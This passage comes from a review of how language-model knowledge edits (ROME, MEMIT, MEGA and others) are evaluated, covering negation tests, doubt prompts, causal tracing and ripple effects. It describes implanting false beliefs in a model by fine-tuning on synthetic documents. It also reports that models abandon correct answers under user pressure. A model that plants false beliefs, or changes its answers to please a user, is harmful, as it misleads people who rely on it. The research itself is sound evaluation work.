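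Comparing two objects also misses changes in the probability of every other word. After the Louvre edit, for example, "Vatican" became more probable too. The researchers therefore measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions for the next token. For ROME on GPT-J, the divergence was about five times as large with the extra sentence as without it, and for MEMIT it was about eleven times as large.

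Any written list of prompts covers only a few of the places where an edit could do harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, generated test inputs without writing text. They took the embeddings of a CounterFact prompt's tokens and added random noise. If $E$ contains the embeddings, the altered input is

$$\tilde{E} = E + \Delta, \qquad \Delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

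where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Some inputs have noise only on the subject, some only on the relation and some on the whole prompt. The researchers ran each input through the model before and after editing, and compared the two lists of numbers at the last token by their cosine similarity. A value of 100 per cent means that the lists point in the same direction.

After a long series of edits with AlphaEdit, a more recent method related to MEMIT, GPT-2 XL had an edit success of 99.6 per cent and a similarity of 67.7 per cent. On ordinary text related to the edited facts, the similarity was 75.6 per cent. Llama 3 8B had an edit success of 98.6 per cent and a similarity of 83.3 per cent, or 74.0 per cent on the related text.

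The edits clearly changed more than the answers to the edited prompts. But a similarity of 67.7 per cent doesn't mean that the model lost a third of its knowledge, and we can't compare it directly with a success rate. A slightly altered version of the edited prompt may also still express the edited fact, and then the model's response should change. The method is most useful for comparing editing techniques on the same model.

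### Negated prompts and true-or-false questions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, used negation to test nine editing methods in two ways. They first added "not" to the test prompt. If an edit makes English the native language of Danielle Darrieux, the model shouldn't complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not ___" with "English". They also edited the model with the statement that her language is *not* English and then asked what it is.

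In the other test, the model had to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. The table gives MEMIT's results on Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of cases in which the model produced the edit target.

| Collection | Edited with "is", tested with "is" | Edited with "is", tested with "is not" | Edited with "is not", tested with "is" | Edited statement judged true |
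|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 64.6 |
| zsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 | 60.9 |

On three of the collections, "not" made surprisingly little difference. The way these methods work helps to explain this. They choose one table of parameters $W$ in a middle layer and look at the list of numbers $k$ that enters it at the last token of the subject, here "Darrieux". They then work out which output $m$ would make the model say "English", and look for a change $\Delta$ such that

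$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx m$$

A left-to-right model computes $k$ before it reaches the words after the subject. In this template, $k is therefore the same for "is" and "is not", and the edit acts on both prompts in the same way. Only later parts of the model can account for the "not".

Liu, Xu and colleagues compare edits to adversarial attacks, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture makes a program label a panda as a gibbon. Both search for the smallest change that produces the desired output, whether or not that change makes sense. In their tests on Wiki-Counterfact, Llama 3 edited with each of the nine methods produced the edit target after "is not" only 4.2 to 8.2 per cent of the time. These figures don't support their claim that all nine methods fail completely under negation on all four collections.

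The negation test also lacks a control. Unedited BERT often repeated its answer when the prompt contained "not". The study doesn't report how often the unedited Llama 3 would complete the negated prompt about Darrieux's language with "French", so some of the failures may come from the model's usual trouble with negation. This objection applies less to the reversed experiment, because its test prompt contains no "not". But the editing method still trains the model to produce "English", so the result may reflect the method's objective more than the model's grasp of the statement.

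The true-or-false results are some evidence that the edit did more than teach the model a set response. The researchers left out statements that the model judged true both before and after the edit, so an unedited model would score zero. MEMIT reached 64.6 per cent on CounterFact. In those cases, the edit changed the model's judgement to "True", an answer that never appeared in the edit. Learning only to say "English" after "Darrieux" would not explain this change. The edit might instead have made the model accept other false statements about the same people too, but the study doesn't test this. With Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT scored only 37.3 per cent on the same test, although its edit success was 93.4.

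### Challenging the new answer

Cao, Wang and Schütze used two prompts that cast doubt on an edit. The first repeats the question and the new answer, adds that this "contradicts my understanding", and asks for the correct answer. The second states the old fact and includes an apology, as if the model had already conceded. The table shows how often, as a percentage, the edited model still gave the edit target for 120 CounterFact edits.

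| Method | GPT-2 XL, no doubt | First doubt prompt | Second doubt prompt | Llama 2 7B, no doubt | First doubt prompt | Second doubt prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 | 36 | 7 | 100 | 3 | 41 |
| MEMIT | 81 | 25 | 3 | 100 | 12 | 54 |
| New fact and examples in the prompt | 99 | 6 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| SAKE | 99 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 92 | 96 |
| MEGA | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 97 |

An edit that works every time on a plain prompt can therefore fail almost every time under mild pressure. How much the success rate falls depends on both the wording and the model. With ROME, the second prompt lowered it much more than the first in GPT-2 XL, while the reverse was true in Llama 2.

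These figures need to be compared with results for facts the models learned in training, which the study doesn't provide. In the conversations that Dutta and colleagues ran, Llama 3.2 3B changed nearly all its correct answers, even though the facts were unedited. A model that changes its answer about an edited fact under pressure may therefore do the same for any other fact.

SAKE and MEGA, the latter developed by Cao, Wang and Schütze, withstand both prompts, but this doesn't show that the stored fact has changed. Neither method alters the model's parameters. A detector checks whether a prompt is about the edited fact, and if it is, the method shifts the model's activations towards the new answer as it runs. The user's objection has little effect because the method intervenes again each time. The original fact is presumably still stored, and the original answer would return if someone switched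 the intervention off.

In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues proposed a broader standard in *Believe It or Not*. They treat an implanted fact as deep if the model applies it in related tasks, such as rough estimates several steps removed from the fact, and if the fact survives direct challenges and the model's own scrutiny. They also train classifiers on the model's activations to check whether the model represents the new fact the same way it represents statements it learned to be true.

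By this standard, putting the fact in a prompt or editing selected parameters did not implant facts deeply, but fine-tuning on many artificial documents that all took the new fact for granted often did. The documents present the fact in many contexts, which a single edited sentence can't do. The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. These claims remained fragile, and the classifiers could distinguish them from genuine facts. Depth therefore depends on the claim as well as the method, which is a problem for tests that use only implausible edits.

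### Does an edit work where the fact is stored?

If researchers knew where a model stores a fact, they could check whether an edit had replaced it there. ROME seemed to make this possible. Meng and colleagues had searched for facts using causal tracing, which disrupts and then restores a model's processing. (Saynova and colleagues later used the same procedure to compare recall with guessing.) The search pointed to middle layers, and ROME edits one of them.

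In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that the strength of a layer's tracing result hardly predicted how well an edit to that layer worked. Edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had shown little sign of the fact. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer stored the fact. The edit may override the old answer before it reaches the output, without replacing the answer's source. Tracing could still correctly identify which parts of the model matter for recall, since changing an answer is a different task from retrieving it.

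Cao, Wang and Schütze instead looked at what had changed after an edit. Each component of the model adds its output to a running total, $h$. They measured the contribution of a component with output $c$ to an answer $y$ as

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

and compared this number before and after editing, for about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method. After successful edits, components in the middle and later layers did most to promote the new answer, and several kinds of component worked against the old one. The pattern was similar for ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and new facts in the prompt, even though the last of these leaves the parameters unchanged.

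They used the result to decide where MEGA should intervene in GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. Shifting activations in layers 15 to 40 gave 99 per cent edit success, compared with 22 per cent for layers 0 to 25. Layers 31 to 47 worked equally well, so the analysis identified a broad region rather than a specific location. It shows where an edit influences the answer, but not whether the original fact has gone.

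### Which other answers should change?

The tests of consequences assume that we can tell what follows from an edit. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues argued in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is often undefined. An edit specifies one new fact but not which other beliefs to keep. If Dante was born in Ravenna, his parents may have lived there, or his mother may have been travelling. He may or may not have grown up in Florence. Philosophers have studied for decades how to revise a set of beliefs, but they haven't settled on a general answer.

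The benchmarks contain many such cases. In one MQuAKE record, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model is then asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters, and the edits imply "Beijing", so that is the expected answer. But a sensible reader might conclude that the edited statements are wrong or refer to a different James Watt.

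A more basic problem with the logical-rules benchmark is that its main example relies on a reasonable guess, not a logical consequence. An edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the model is then supposed to change her husband's nationality too, because spouses typically share a citizenship. They don't always, so a model that leaves the husband British has made no mistake.

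Edits can also interfere with one another. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that in a widely used set of 3,000 MQuAKE records, edits from other records made the expected answers wrong in 998 cases, which matters when a tester applies all the edits at once. MQuAKE's creators corrected the set in September 2024, so earlier scores on many simultaneous edits may not be comparable with later ones.

The RippleEdits paper acknowledges that it is unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect, and it limits its questions to facts within two steps of the edit. Hase and colleagues instead built an artificial dataset from Wikidata in which the probabilities are known. Testers can then calculate exactly how much an ideal reasoner would change each related belief and compare the model with that. This gives a clear standard, but the artificial world is much simpler than the one that models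 learn about.

The objection is strongest for uncertain consequences and implausible edits. It doesn't justify the error when a model gives the new prime minister's name but still gives the old one's wife as the prime minister's spouse. It also doesn't explain why mentioning Danielle Darrieux should affect the model's answer about Montesquieu's native language.

A more modest defence of the usual tests is that many corrections are narrow. A company may only want its model to give the right opening year for a museum when a visitor asks. Few other answers depend on that year, so edit success and generalisation measure most of what the company needs, provided the model writes its answers freely. The tests are much less adequate for a new prime minister or a change of ownership, where users will ask about the consequences. In both cases the company still has to check for damage, including in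 conversations that mention the museum and then turn to something else.
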